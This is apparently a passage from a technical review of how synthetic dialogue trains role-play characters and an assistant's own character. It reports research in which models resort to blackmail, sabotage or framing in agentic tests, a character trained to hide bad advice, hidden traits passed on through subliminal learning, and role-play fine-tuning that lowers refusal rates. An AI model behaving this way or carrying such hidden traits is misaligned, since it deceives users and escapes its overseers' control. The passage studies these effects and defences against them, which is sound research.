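Self-distillation improved the first attempt, but further attempts added less because they were more alike. On the puzzles, showing the teacher more varied solutions from other models didn't help. On the science questions, the self-distilled models were less certain about each token than the others, even though their attempts solved fewer new questions. A role-play developer who checked only for varied wording could miss this narrowing.

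In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when the extra information given to the teacher was a set of written safety rules. The student, a small Qwen model that reads images and text, began to give shorter, more cautious and more similar answers. Its answers beat the original model's in only 25% of helpfulness comparisons, against 51% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The student wasn't copying the rules, since it used hardly any of their words. Wen and colleagues explain that the rules mainly describe what to avoid, so a short refusal is enough to follow them. Fine-tuning the teacher beforehand on a mixture of rule-following and fuller answers reduced the problem.

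A profile made up mostly of prohibitions might affect a character similarly, but nobody has tested this. The results also don't transfer directly to the role-play methods in use. Ditto has no teacher to rate the student's attempts, and KuaiRP's teacher is a separately trained role-play model that isn't shown a sample reply.

### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have trained student models on equal amounts of model-written and human-written role-play dialogue and then measured how varied their characters are. Studies that directly examine characters have tested only whether the generator's characters are alike. The evidence on whether students copy that sameness comes mostly from metaphors and general questions, and the evidence on filtering from news summaries and simulated users. Studies of whether the narrowing compounds over successive models used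 encyclopedia articles, children's stories, pictures and simple statistical models.

*PLACES* (2023) is the closest comparison for dialogue, although its chatbots did not play characters. It fine-tuned a small chatbot on either model-written conversations or one of two collections of human conversations. People who talked to the resulting chatbots rated them similarly, with a significant difference only in interestingness.

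The missing experiment would need little new material. The human-written sessions that Zhou and colleagues released for *CharacterGLM* come with profiles, and a generator could write the same number of sessions, of the same length, from those profiles. Two copies of one student model could train on one set each, then play several hundred new characters, each in several conversations. If the student trained on human dialogues played a clearly wider range while fitting the profiles equally well, the generator would be the likely cause of the narrowing. If both were equally narrow, the cause would more likely be the student's earlier training or fine-tuning itself.

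## Training an assistant's own character on dialogues it wrote

The model plays Donald Rennie only while his profile is in the system prompt. If a developer deletes the profile, the next user gets the default assistant. A developer who wants the assistant itself to be candid or gentle, without a profile, has to train that character into the model. Language models usually write the dialogues for this training, and the model being trained often writes some of them. A narrow range of characters is less of a problem here, because the developer wants only one. The risks are that the dialogues teach the model something besides that character, and that the character appears only in conversations like those in training.

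### From a list of traits to a trained assistant

Maiya and colleagues begin with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter." They wrote one for each of eleven characters: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (candid and devoted to humanity's good) and misaligned, which hides bad advice behind a helpful manner. They trained each character into three small chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

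The next stage is distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. Training then makes the teacher's reply c more likely and the student's own reply r less likely, by lowering the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(c)}{P_0(c)} - \log\frac{P(r)}{P_0(r)}\right]\right)$$

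P is the probability the student gives a reply now, P₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The team set β to 0.1. At the start, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If c becomes 148 times as likely and r becomes 1/148 as likely, the bracket is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. Because r is what the default assistant would have said, training moves the student away from that character as well as towards the new one.

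In the last stage the student writes its own training data. With the constitution back in its prompt, it answers ten requests 1,000 times each, including requests for a diary entry, a biography of itself and a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The copies have complete freedom in half of these conversations and are invited to reflect on who they are in the rest. As in SPASM, the turns are relabelled so that each copy can write as the assistant. The team then fine-tunes the student on all 12,000 texts without the constitution in the prompt.

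Ditto also generated dialogues with a description in the prompt and left the description out during training. Developers still use this method, now with more training stages. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains a model first on documents about its constitution and then on answers it wrote with the constitution in the prompt. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a judge checks replies against the rules.

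### What the self-written stage added

Maiya and colleagues tested how well a trained model keeps its character. They had the original model answer a question in its usual manner, then asked the trained model to continue the answer. A classifier predicted which of the eleven characters had written the continuation. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores, where 1 means every prediction was correct.

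| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The fully trained models also kept their characters better when the prompt told them to stop role-playing, and on average they kept them better than models that got their character from a system prompt. An LLM judge found the fully trained models' replies more coherent than those of the distilled models in 75% to 88% of comparisons.

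It is unclear how much of this comes from the model having written the texts itself. The last stage adds about 8 million tokens of training to the 6 million used in distillation, and no student in the comparison was instead given 8 million more tokens of distillation or of another model's reflections. The researchers suggest varying the amount and source of these texts. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the model that had taught the students their characters.

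Exaggerated characters could also score higher with the classifier, since they are easier to recognise. The researchers consider their characters more realistic than those produced by steering, which means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, but some of their printed examples are less reassuring. Asked to invite five historical figures to dinner, the remorseful assistant apologises and offers a list after distillation. After the self-written stage, it begs pardon in almost every sentence and asks to try again. Leonardo da Vinci, Einstein and Frida Kahlo are on both lists and on the original model's, so the training changed the manner far more than the choice of guests. In another example, the training did change the subject of a haiku. The original Llama wrote about snow and moonlight, the distilled humorous version still wrote about snow, and only the fully trained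 one compared its thoughts to popcorn.

The self-reflections risk being repetitive because all 10,000 were written from just ten requests. The researchers found the conversations far more varied, and report that including them in training made model collapse less severe. Shorter conversations lacked creativity, while longer ones more often became too esoteric to follow.

The sampling settings also favour common wording. The team sampled the texts at a temperature of 0.7, which raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and rescales the results. This is close to the exponent of 1.5 in the toy calculation about Skerry Head, but it applies to single tokens rather than whole characters.

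Training also seems to have homogenised the three models. The team repeatedly offered each model two of about 150 traits, let it adopt one without saying which, and had a judge infer its choice. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the traits was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The developer wanted this convergence, but companies that used similar constitutions would also end up with similar assistants.

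The team also tested three of the characters on five standard benchmarks and reports notable losses only for the misaligned one, whose constitution calls for misleading answers. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular false beliefs, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% for the flourishing character and 47.4% for the loving one. Qwen also gained more than ten points on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, so looking only at overall performance would miss these changes.

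### Traits that nobody wrote into the data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that training data can pass on traits that no reader would notice in it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything except numbers. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats. After training, the student names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

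Cloud and colleagues explained this by the fact that teacher and student start as the same model. A simplified version of the argument treats the teacher's love of cats as a small change δ in its weights. If the matrix J records how each weight affects the numbers a model writes, the teacher's output differs from the student's by Jδ. A training step of size η that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by Δ = ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between the two changes is

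$$\delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the numbers moves the student towards the teacher's weights in general, and the student may also pick up the teacher's preference for cats. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different and the overlap could be negative. The argument gives the direction of the change but not its size.

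In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared start matters, using small base models that differ in known ways. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table's second column gives the share of students that preferred the animal more than every control did, and the third gives the median gain among those students.

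| Pythia teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is much stronger with one. In a second family of models, the median gain was 9.6 points when the model was the same and 2.5 points when both the weights and the training data differed.

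This work needs comparisons with controls because fine-tuning shifts a model's preferences even when the data isn't designed to. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found irregular shifts even when the training data came from a model with no assigned preference, with the largest shifts in the preferences that were strongest before training.

Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. When the trait came from a prompt, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and an opinion such as "AI is superior to humans" didn't transfer. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights W₀ and learns a small addition:

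$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here α sets the size of the addition, and r, the rank, limits how many independent directions it can use. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, training at rank 8 adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that transfer is typically absent without LoRA or some other constraint on training. But Tang and colleagues produced transfer by training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary.

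The system prompt mattered as much as rank. At rank 64, a Qwen student with a learned preference for wolves named them in 46% of replies when tested with the system prompt used in training, compared with 9% before training. Without that prompt, it named them in 13%. Switching off the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect.

### Whether self-written dialogues could carry hidden traits

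Maiya and colleagues have a model write its own training data partly because they want subliminal learning to pass the finer points of a character from one version to the next. Their set-up also meets most of the conditions for passing on unwanted traits. The same model writes the data and is trained on it, and they use LoRA at rank 64, the rank at which Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer for several animals in Qwen 2.5 7B. Of the three models that Maiya and colleagues trained, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B showed the effect in Nief and colleagues' experiments, while Llama 3.1 did not.

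However, a model learns nothing on average from text it wrote under identical conditions, because it already gives that text the right probability. It learns from whatever differed when the text was written, chiefly the prompt that the developers later remove. Training can therefore teach it all the prompt's effects on the text, including side effects. In Maiya and colleagues' template, each assistant, even the loving one, "has a deep desire to act on the world" to express its traits, and does not publicly disclose what they are. The trained model could pick up ambition or secrecy from these lines, and the tests of robustness, coherence and ability wouldn't reveal it.

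Dialogue can also carry more hidden signals than lists of numbers. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which traits passed through code, written reasoning and even paraphrases of text that contradicted the trait. In some, opinions about a person or organisation passed between different models through ordinary prose. Generating the dialogues with another company's model therefore gives partial protection at best.

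Methods in which a teacher rates the student's own words may transfer more of the teacher's traits. Tang and colleagues found that the student picked up the teacher's preferences more consistently, and with less training, when it learnt from the teacher's probabilities for every next token. A few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. KuaiRP used this kind of training to transfer its characters' manner to a fresh copy of the base model. Nobody has reported checking whether the training transferred anything else.

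### Traits picked up from other characters

An assistant can also pick up traits from characters it was only supposed to write about. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers had a model write 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the asker becomes rude and the helper gives subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write these stories on request, then tested it in ordinary conversations about problems that were not in the stories. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. A copy trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

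In a second experiment, the characters never stated the trait. They gave good advice about spreadsheets, but descriptions of their posture and hands suggested that they disliked the work. Two judges removed any story that stated this dislike outright. After training on 4,000 of these stories, another model's assistant became less likely to choose a spreadsheet task when offered one.

The assistant picked up more habits from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters often mentioned bees and dismissive ones often mentioned crows, the assistant mostly picked up the habit of mentioning bees. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it picked up the dismissive characters' habit more often.

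If role-play dialogues work the same way, the default assistant is less likely to pick up a distrust of doctors from Rennie than from a kind, articulate companion. A developer who searched a dataset only for villains could miss helpful characters with one bad habit, which would influence the assistant more. Homogenised characters would make this worse, because a character who already sounds like the assistant is more likely to influence it. However, the experiment used stories without profiles. In a role-play record, the profile accounts for the character's behaviour, which may keep the behaviour tied to that profile. The experiment would be easy to repeat with profiles.

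### Screening the data

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a way to look for such shifts before training. Lambert explains the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Starting from a description of a trait, a program prompts a model to show it and then to suppress it, and compares the model's average internal activity h in the two cases:

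$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{show}} - \bar{h}_{\text{suppress}}$$

The assistant axis is a similar difference of averages. Steering adds v to the model's activity to strengthen the trait, or subtracts v to weaken it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can have the same result as steering, if training in effect adds a fixed amount to the activity in the direction of v.

To screen a dataset, a developer measures how far each reply lies along v. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that this can identify data that will give a model the trait. It helps to compare each reply with the one the model would have given to the same prompt. If a candidate reply lies at 3 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own at 1, training on many such replies should make the model more sycophantic. *Concept Influence* combines the vectors with estimates of how much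 each example would change the model's weights, and reports higher accuracy.

Screening Rennie's dialogues would flag a lot of rudeness that the developer wants, so the scores are more useful for an assistant's dialogues than for a cast of characters. The developer also has to think of a trait before screening for it, and nobody would have built a vector for liking wolves.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) avoids that problem by searching for a prompt that describes any trait hidden in the data. Its hardest test used preference pairs, the kind of data that Maiya and colleagues use for distillation. The researchers chose 25,000 pairs from 740,000 by how strongly a prompt for sycophancy or misalignment would make a model favour the preferred reply. Training on these pairs increased the trait, and the selection method also works across different models.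 The search recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait. A developer could try the search on character data without guessing in advance what might be wrong.

### Villains and refusals

Role-play training can also weaken safety behaviour that a model already has. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned 95 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each on a different character. On a standard set of harmful requests, the average refusal rate fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. They then trained three models on ten of the characters and averaged the refusal rates over three such sets:

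| Model | Before | After role-play fine-tuning | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

Some of the drop might have happened with any fine-tuning data. Earlier research that Zhao and colleagues cite found that even harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, and their study has no group of models fine-tuned on something other than characters. But a general effect of fine-tuning can't explain why refusal rates differed between characters, from 23.5% for a murderer from a horror film to 94% for a queen, with villains generally doing worst. Training a model to play villains undid some of its caution, while the study of OLMo showed that preference training made one model worse at playing them.

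The safeguard finds the risky replies in each character's training data. Zhao and colleagues give a reply y to a prompt x two scores. Each is the logarithm of how much more likely y becomes under a certain system prompt than with no system prompt. One system prompt contains the character's profile, and the other adds unsafe instructions to it. A reply counts as risky if the unsafe score is higher. Both scores subtract the same quantity, so the rule reduces to

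$$P_{\text{unsafe}}(y \mid x) > P_{\text{role}}(y \mid x)$$

The student still learns from these replies, but an extra term in the loss keeps its predictions for them close to the original model's. About 40% of the murderer's replies counted as risky, compared with about 20% of a well-known physicist's. The safeguard hardly changed the role-play scores, but those scores only count words shared with a reference reply, so they might not reveal whether a villain had become tamer.

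After role-play training, Llama resisted far fewer deliberate attempts to get round its safety training, but Qwen and Gemma resisted slightly more. The researchers think the latter two resisted more because some attacks hide requests in code or ciphers, which the fine-tuned models had become worse at reading. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and each copy was trained on a single character. The results therefore don't show how much caution a large model would lose if it were trained on thousands of characters, most of them harmless, and then went back to being the assistant.

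### How far a trained character reaches

An assistant's character has to hold in situations its developers didn't foresee. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. They trained copies of the model on different sets of model-written conversations, then tested each copy in fictional scenarios where it worked as an agent and could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They measured how often each copy used one of these methods.

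| Added training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, with the bait refused | 30 million | 15% |
| The same situations, with ethical reasons given | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the right action, but training on them had little effect. For the next row, the team generated replies using a prompt that encouraged careful ethical reasoning, then removed the prompt before training. The advice conversations are much less like the test, because the user has the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it. Training on them worked as well as training on the largest set, with a twenty-eighth of the data, and also gave the best results on a separate, broader audit.

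Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. Self-written data can therefore improve a model's character, provided that the rewritten replies are better than what the model would say unprompted.

In another experiment, the team trained a base model on generated documents about the constitution and on fiction about AIs behaving well, before teaching it to chat. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail, and the reduction persisted through later reinforcement learning. This fits with *Story Imprinting*, where narration also taught an assistant how to behave in conversation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts earlier, by inserting a model's first-person reflections on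 the text into the pre-training documents.

Anthropic's later assessment is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training on material close to the test fixed behaviour on the test but changed little else. They present the advice and the stories as exceptions that took many attempts to find. They tested only a few kinds of misconduct, and say they don't fully understand why the successful methods work. Their results are evidence that training can generalise more widely, but Lindsey's statement is better evidence of what usually happens.

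When they gave the AI in a test scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved considerably more often. They suggest that the model relied less on its trained character and more on what it had learnt about fictional AIs in pre-training. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with these methods, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. If part of an assistant's good character depends on its name, a role-play profile that begins "You are Donald Rennie" may remove some of that character as well as the assistant's politeness.

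## Methods for keeping characters distinct

A cast needs many characters that stay different from one another, whereas an assistant needs only one. Some of the methods described earlier improve characters one at a time. Relabelled histories keep a model from taking over the other speaker's role, and KuaiRP's profile filter and repetition reward work within a single character's dialogues. Keeping Donald Rennie from becoming too much like his neighbours requires changing who writes the characters' words or how the generator chooses them.

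### Taking the speech from novels

One way to keep characters distinct is to take dialogue from novels, since novelists have already written thousands of characters who don't talk alike. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took its dialogue from 771 books on a readers' list of the best ever written. The dataset has 17,966 characters and 29,798 conversations of about 13 utterances each.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did most of the processing. It went through each book in pieces, extracted the conversations, and described the setting of each one and what every character wanted from it. After matching up each character's different names, it wrote their profile from all the scenes they appear in. All the speech comes from the book, but Claude infers actions and private thoughts where the book doesn't give them.

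Suppose Rennie came from a novel in which a visitor mentions his hand, and he says "Wind's getting up" and shuts the door. The training record would keep his words. Claude would write his profile, the visitor's reason for calling, and perhaps a thought such as "She means well, but I'll not have a doctor in this house." About half of the records include such thoughts, and in those records the training loss covers both thoughts and speech. The student therefore learns human speech together with a model's idea of what people think. If Claude gives every gruff man a tender secret, their thoughts will make them alike again. However, the 70-billion-parameter student scored lower on the team's test when trained without the thoughts (56.0) than with them (59.1).

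In that test, a model plays all the characters in a scene from a book, and GPT-4o deducts points for faults, using the original conversation as a reference. The only comparison with synthetic data is indirect. Llama 3.1 70B scored 55.5 before training, and Higgs-Llama-3-70B, another company's role-play model trained on generated dialogues, scored 54.7. These scores give little support to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that authentic data matters, because the gap is within the variation between runs and Higgs, as its name suggests, started from an earlier Llama. Higgs also did better than Llama 3.1 on a personality test and much worse on a test of characters' decisions. A fair comparison would require training the same model on generated versions of the same scenes.

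There is better evidence that the novels improved role-play than that they made the characters more distinct. Three annotators gave the 8-billion-parameter student 4.6 out of 10, compared with 3.6 for the Llama model it came from. But in Xiao and colleagues' questionnaire, the student's characters clustered far more tightly than the original Llama's. This may be partly because, as Wang and colleagues report, their models answered interview questions too briefly or declined to answer after training on novels. When the team added a request for honest and detailed replies, the student matched characters' known personalities better than Llama did, at 75.8% against 65.0%. A questionnaire may therefore understate how different the student's characters are.

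In a scene printed in *ACTOR* (2026), an untuned Qwen model played two characters discussing a model of a dome, and both characters repeated almost the same description of a handshake. The *CoSER* student avoided this and asked about the dome's shape, but the conversation soon turned to general reassurance.

### Fitting the profile to the scene

A single scene rarely shows everything in a character's profile. *BEYOND DIALOGUE* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extracted 3,552 dialogues by 311 characters from 123 novels and scripts. Only 4.2% of the dialogues fully matched the character's existing profile in traits, speaking style and personality. Training on such mismatches teaches a student model to ignore parts of a profile, the problem that KuaiRP's filter later addressed.

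People collected the original trait lists. GPT-4o then extracted the dialogue, reconstructed the scene around it and discarded any dialogue that contradicted the profile. It deleted traits that the scene didn't show and added ratings of the character's emotions and closeness to the other speaker. It also explained which sentences showed which traits, and the student model trained on these explanations as separate exercises. The table gives percentages for a small Qwen model. A dialogue fits its profile if it passes on all five of the team's dimensions.

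| Training | Fits profile (GPT-4o judging) | Fits profile (Claude 3 Opus judging) | People prefer it to GPT-4o | Judge picks the right speaker out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 34.7 | 38.3 | 83.3 |
| Novel dialogues, full profiles | 38.0 | 44.7 | 64.0 | 82.0 |
| Novel dialogues, trimmed profiles | 44.7 | 49.3 | 67.3 | 87.3 |
| Trimmed profiles and trait exercises | 56.3 | 53.0 | 71.0 | 87.3 |

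All of these student models trained on dialogue from novels, so the results don't show how it compares with generated dialogue. The largest gain in people's preference came before any trimming, but nine tenths of that training set was ordinary small talk. No student was trained on small talk alone, so the novels' contribution is unknown. The trait exercises look less useful when Claude is the judge, adding about 4 points instead of the 12 they add when GPT-4o judges. GPT-4o also wrote the exercises, and the tasks it judged were nearly identical to them.

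The last column comes closest to measuring distinctness. The judge reads a dialogue with the names hidden and chooses among four characters. Trimming the profiles raised the score by about 5 points, which is roughly the standard error of each score.

Yu and colleagues put the cost of extracting and trimming dialogue from novels at about 6 cents per dialogue, compared with $1.50 by hand. Copyright is a bigger obstacle than cost. Wang and colleagues don't distribute the novels' raw text and require anyone who builds on their data to obtain the necessary permissions. Novels also can't supply dialogue for a character that a developer has invented.

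### Whether a generator can write inner conflict

A developer could instead hire writers. Liu, Kumdam and colleagues (2026), in *Operation Veja*, argue that good role-play data needs them, because a generator can't write a conflict that it can't play. Their example is a character who wants to share her knowledge but also wants to seem professional and guarded. A person would move between the two wishes, but they say a generator follows only one and makes her either rude or far too open. If it could balance the two, it could already play her, and the training data would be unnecessary.

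One criticism of novels as training data is that a line of dialogue only hints at the deliberation behind it, and a character's past usually appears in the narration. A student model trained only on the dialogue therefore has few examples of how a character's past affects what they say.

Their remedy is to write each profile under four headings: values, experiences, judgements and abilities. Rennie, for example, values looking after himself, has lived through Jean's death, thinks doctors don't listen, and can read the weather. This could help keep similar characters distinct. Rennie and the ferry cook are both gruff, but Rennie is torn between pride and fear for his hand, while the cook might be torn between anger at the church and missing his friends there. If a generator always makes gruffness their dominant trait, the two men will sound the same.

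The pilot used one character, Makise Kurisu, a young scientist from the Japanese visual novel *Steins;Gate*. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote conversations between her and 20 users, following a ten-day storyline. Fifteen people wrote conversations using the same storyline and a detailed profile under the four headings. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared 100 random pairs, judging which dialogue was more believable and more like her. It chose the human dialogue 43 times and the generated one 28 times, with 29 ties.

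The paper calls this a significant win, but if the ties are left out, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The printed prompt also tells the judge to answer A or B, so it is unclear how the ties arose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they compared people with a machine as well as one method with another. They describe giving the detailed profile only to the people, so the generator may also have had less information. In two of the printed verdicts, the generated dialogue lost because Kurisu spoke Chinese and because the scene was sexually aggressive, faults that have little to do with inner conflict. The pilot used only one character, so it can't show whether human writers would keep several characters distinct.

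### Eliciting characters a model already has

Others think that language models can already produce the needed characters and that the difficulty is in bringing them out. Ditto's developers assumed this for famous people. Kang and colleagues extend it to ordinary speakers and blame chat training for the loss of variety. They describe a base model as a mixture of possible speakers. Written as a sum over speakers z, the probability of a line u after the text c is

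$$P(u \mid c) = \sum_z P(u \mid c, z)\,P(z \mid c)$$

Suppose the text so far makes it 20% likely that the speaker, Rennie, is guarded and 80% likely that he is chatty. The developer then adds two of Rennie's earlier lines, and a guarded man is 20 times as likely as a chatty one to say both. The probability that Rennie is guarded rises to (0.2 × 20) / (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1) = 4/4.8, or 83%. Kang and colleagues argue that chat training weakens this adjustment because it rewards a model for keeping the same voice regardless of the text.

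A short list of traits fits many people. If a model gives a character called Rennie a brother in one dialogue and makes him an only child in another, Kang and colleagues would not call this an error, because the list fits both men and each run has picked one. They advise adding any newly invented detail to the text before generating more. A developer would therefore have to generate Rennie's dialogues in order and update his profile between them, which is slower than generating them all at once. A long life story can also narrow the choice to roughly one person.

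The pilot can't settle this disagreement, since its generator was a chat model and may not have been given the profile. Ditto's students were more recognisable than their generators, which is some evidence against a strict ceiling. On the other side, Kang and colleagues tested ordinary users' messages, not characters with conflicting wishes. A direct test would give the same profile to people, a chat model and a base model, then have readers compare the dialogues without knowing their source.

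Writing every dialogue by hand would be too expensive for a cast of thousands. Human writers could instead write a few lines for each character, and a language model could continue from them. Those lines would also add some human data to the training set, which slows the loss of variety over repeated rounds of training.

### Searching for rare people

A model asked for 25 villagers tends to return 25 fairly typical ones. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) try to cover every combination of traits that could occur, including rare ones. Their program calls a language model in two stages. It first decides where each person stands on the traits that matter, then has the model turn each position into a full description.

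For Skerry Head, the traits might be trust in strangers and talkativeness, each scored from 1 to 5. The program spreads 25 points evenly over the square formed by these two scales. One point falls in the corner where talkativeness is highest and trust is lowest, so the model has to write a very talkative person who trusts nobody. Such people will be more common in the dataset than in life, but a developer can later remove some of them.

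The researchers improved the program by automated search. Starting from three versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed changes to the code over 500 rounds. Each new version generated characters for a range of questionnaires, and Gemma 3 27B answered the questions as each character. The search kept the versions whose answers were most spread out on six measures.

The better programs in separate branches of the search made similar changes. They wrote profiles in the first person, replaced childhood memories with beliefs and ways of making decisions, and gave examples of what the person would do in different situations. Rennie's profile, for example, could include "When someone offers me help, I say I've nearly finished, even if I've only just started." Earlier studies found that adding more detail to a profile did little for variety, so the kind of detail may matter more than the amount.

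The team compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people on a Big Five questionnaire. The table shows what share of the human range each method covered.

| Source of the personas | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|
| Program found by the search | 62.9 |
| Program that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote for diversity | 54.1 |
| Nemotron, a persona dataset based on US demographics | 51.5 |
| One of the programs the search started from | 44.0 |
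| A name and nothing else | 28.1 |

A separate group of real people covered 91.1%. The researchers kept all the human answers out of the search, but they used this questionnaire as one of four patterns for the training questionnaires.

Paglieri and colleagues also looked at how the personas behaved. In a scenario where a distracted driver had badly damaged their cars, personas from the simpler methods stayed polite and cooperative, while those from the evolved programs reacted in more varied ways, and some were openly frustrated. These are selected examples, and earlier results showed that variety on a questionnaire is a poor guide to variety elsewhere. They didn't train a student model on dialogues by these personas.

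The search took about 25 million calls to Gemma and three days on Google's specialised chips. Other developers don't have to repeat it, because the team released the best programs, and running one takes little compute. They could also ask a strong model to rewrite their own program. A single rewrite by Claude achieved about half of the search's gain in coverage.

### Asking for several answers at once

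A generator can still give each character the most obvious reply even when the profiles differ widely. Verbalized sampling, which Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy in 2025, prompts the model for several possible answers and an estimate of each one's probability. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that prompts the model for 20 answers sampled at random from the full range.

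With five answers, a visitor's remark about Rennie's hand might produce this list:

| Rennie's reply | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| "It's a scratch. Wind's getting up." | 0.45 |
| "I've had worse off a winch." | 0.25 |
| "Are you a nurse now?" | 0.15 |
| "Have a look, then. You'll not leave till you do." | 0.10 |
| "Jean would have had it bandaged by now." | 0.05 |

A program then picks one reply at random, using the stated probabilities as weights. If the model had been asked for a single reply, it might have given the first one nearly every time. Asking for a list leads it to include others, because five copies of one reply would not meet the request. The remark about Jean reveals more about Rennie than the other replies do, and the model would probably never have produced it if asked for only one.

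The model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each reply. The method also varies one character's replies without comparing them with other characters' replies. Moira Tait's list could contain the same moves in the same order: play it down, mention something worse, tease the visitor, give in, remember the dead. If a developer uses only one reply from each list, most of the generated text is unused.

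### Whether the extra variety is real

Tan and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on teaching materials, not role-play data. Six models wrote mathematics problems and comments on pupils' essays, which the team compared with 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by teachers. The team also tried a prompt that asks for 20 answers reflecting diverse teaching values.

These prompts reduced word overlap, a count of the words and short phrases that pairs of texts share, by 33.6% on average for the two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They had no significant effect on overlap for the open models.

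To find out how much of the gain was superficial, the researchers masked details that are easy to vary. In one human-written problem, a girl named Jada has a sleeping bag rated for 30 degrees. Masking replaces her name and the number with labels, so the same problem about Tom and 20 degrees would become identical to the original. The table shows average word overlap in the mathematics problems before and after masking.

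| Who wrote the problems | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2, verbalized sampling | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, verbalized sampling | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Verbalized sampling lowered GPT-5.2's overlap by 0.34 in the original text but by only 0.16 when names, numbers and symbols were masked, so about half of the reduction came from those details. Across both leading models and both prompts, masking shrank the reduction by 25% to 51%.

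Gemini's masked problems were almost as varied as people's in word overlap, but that doesn't measure what pupils have to do, so a judge model sorted the problems by task. When asked directly, the models wrote calculation exercises 81% of the time. The diversity prompts lowered this to 64%, still well above the 49% in the curriculum. Problems in which a pupil examines someone else's reasoning remained very rare. Characters can be alike in the same way, as with the villagers who all comfort a visitor in the same steps.

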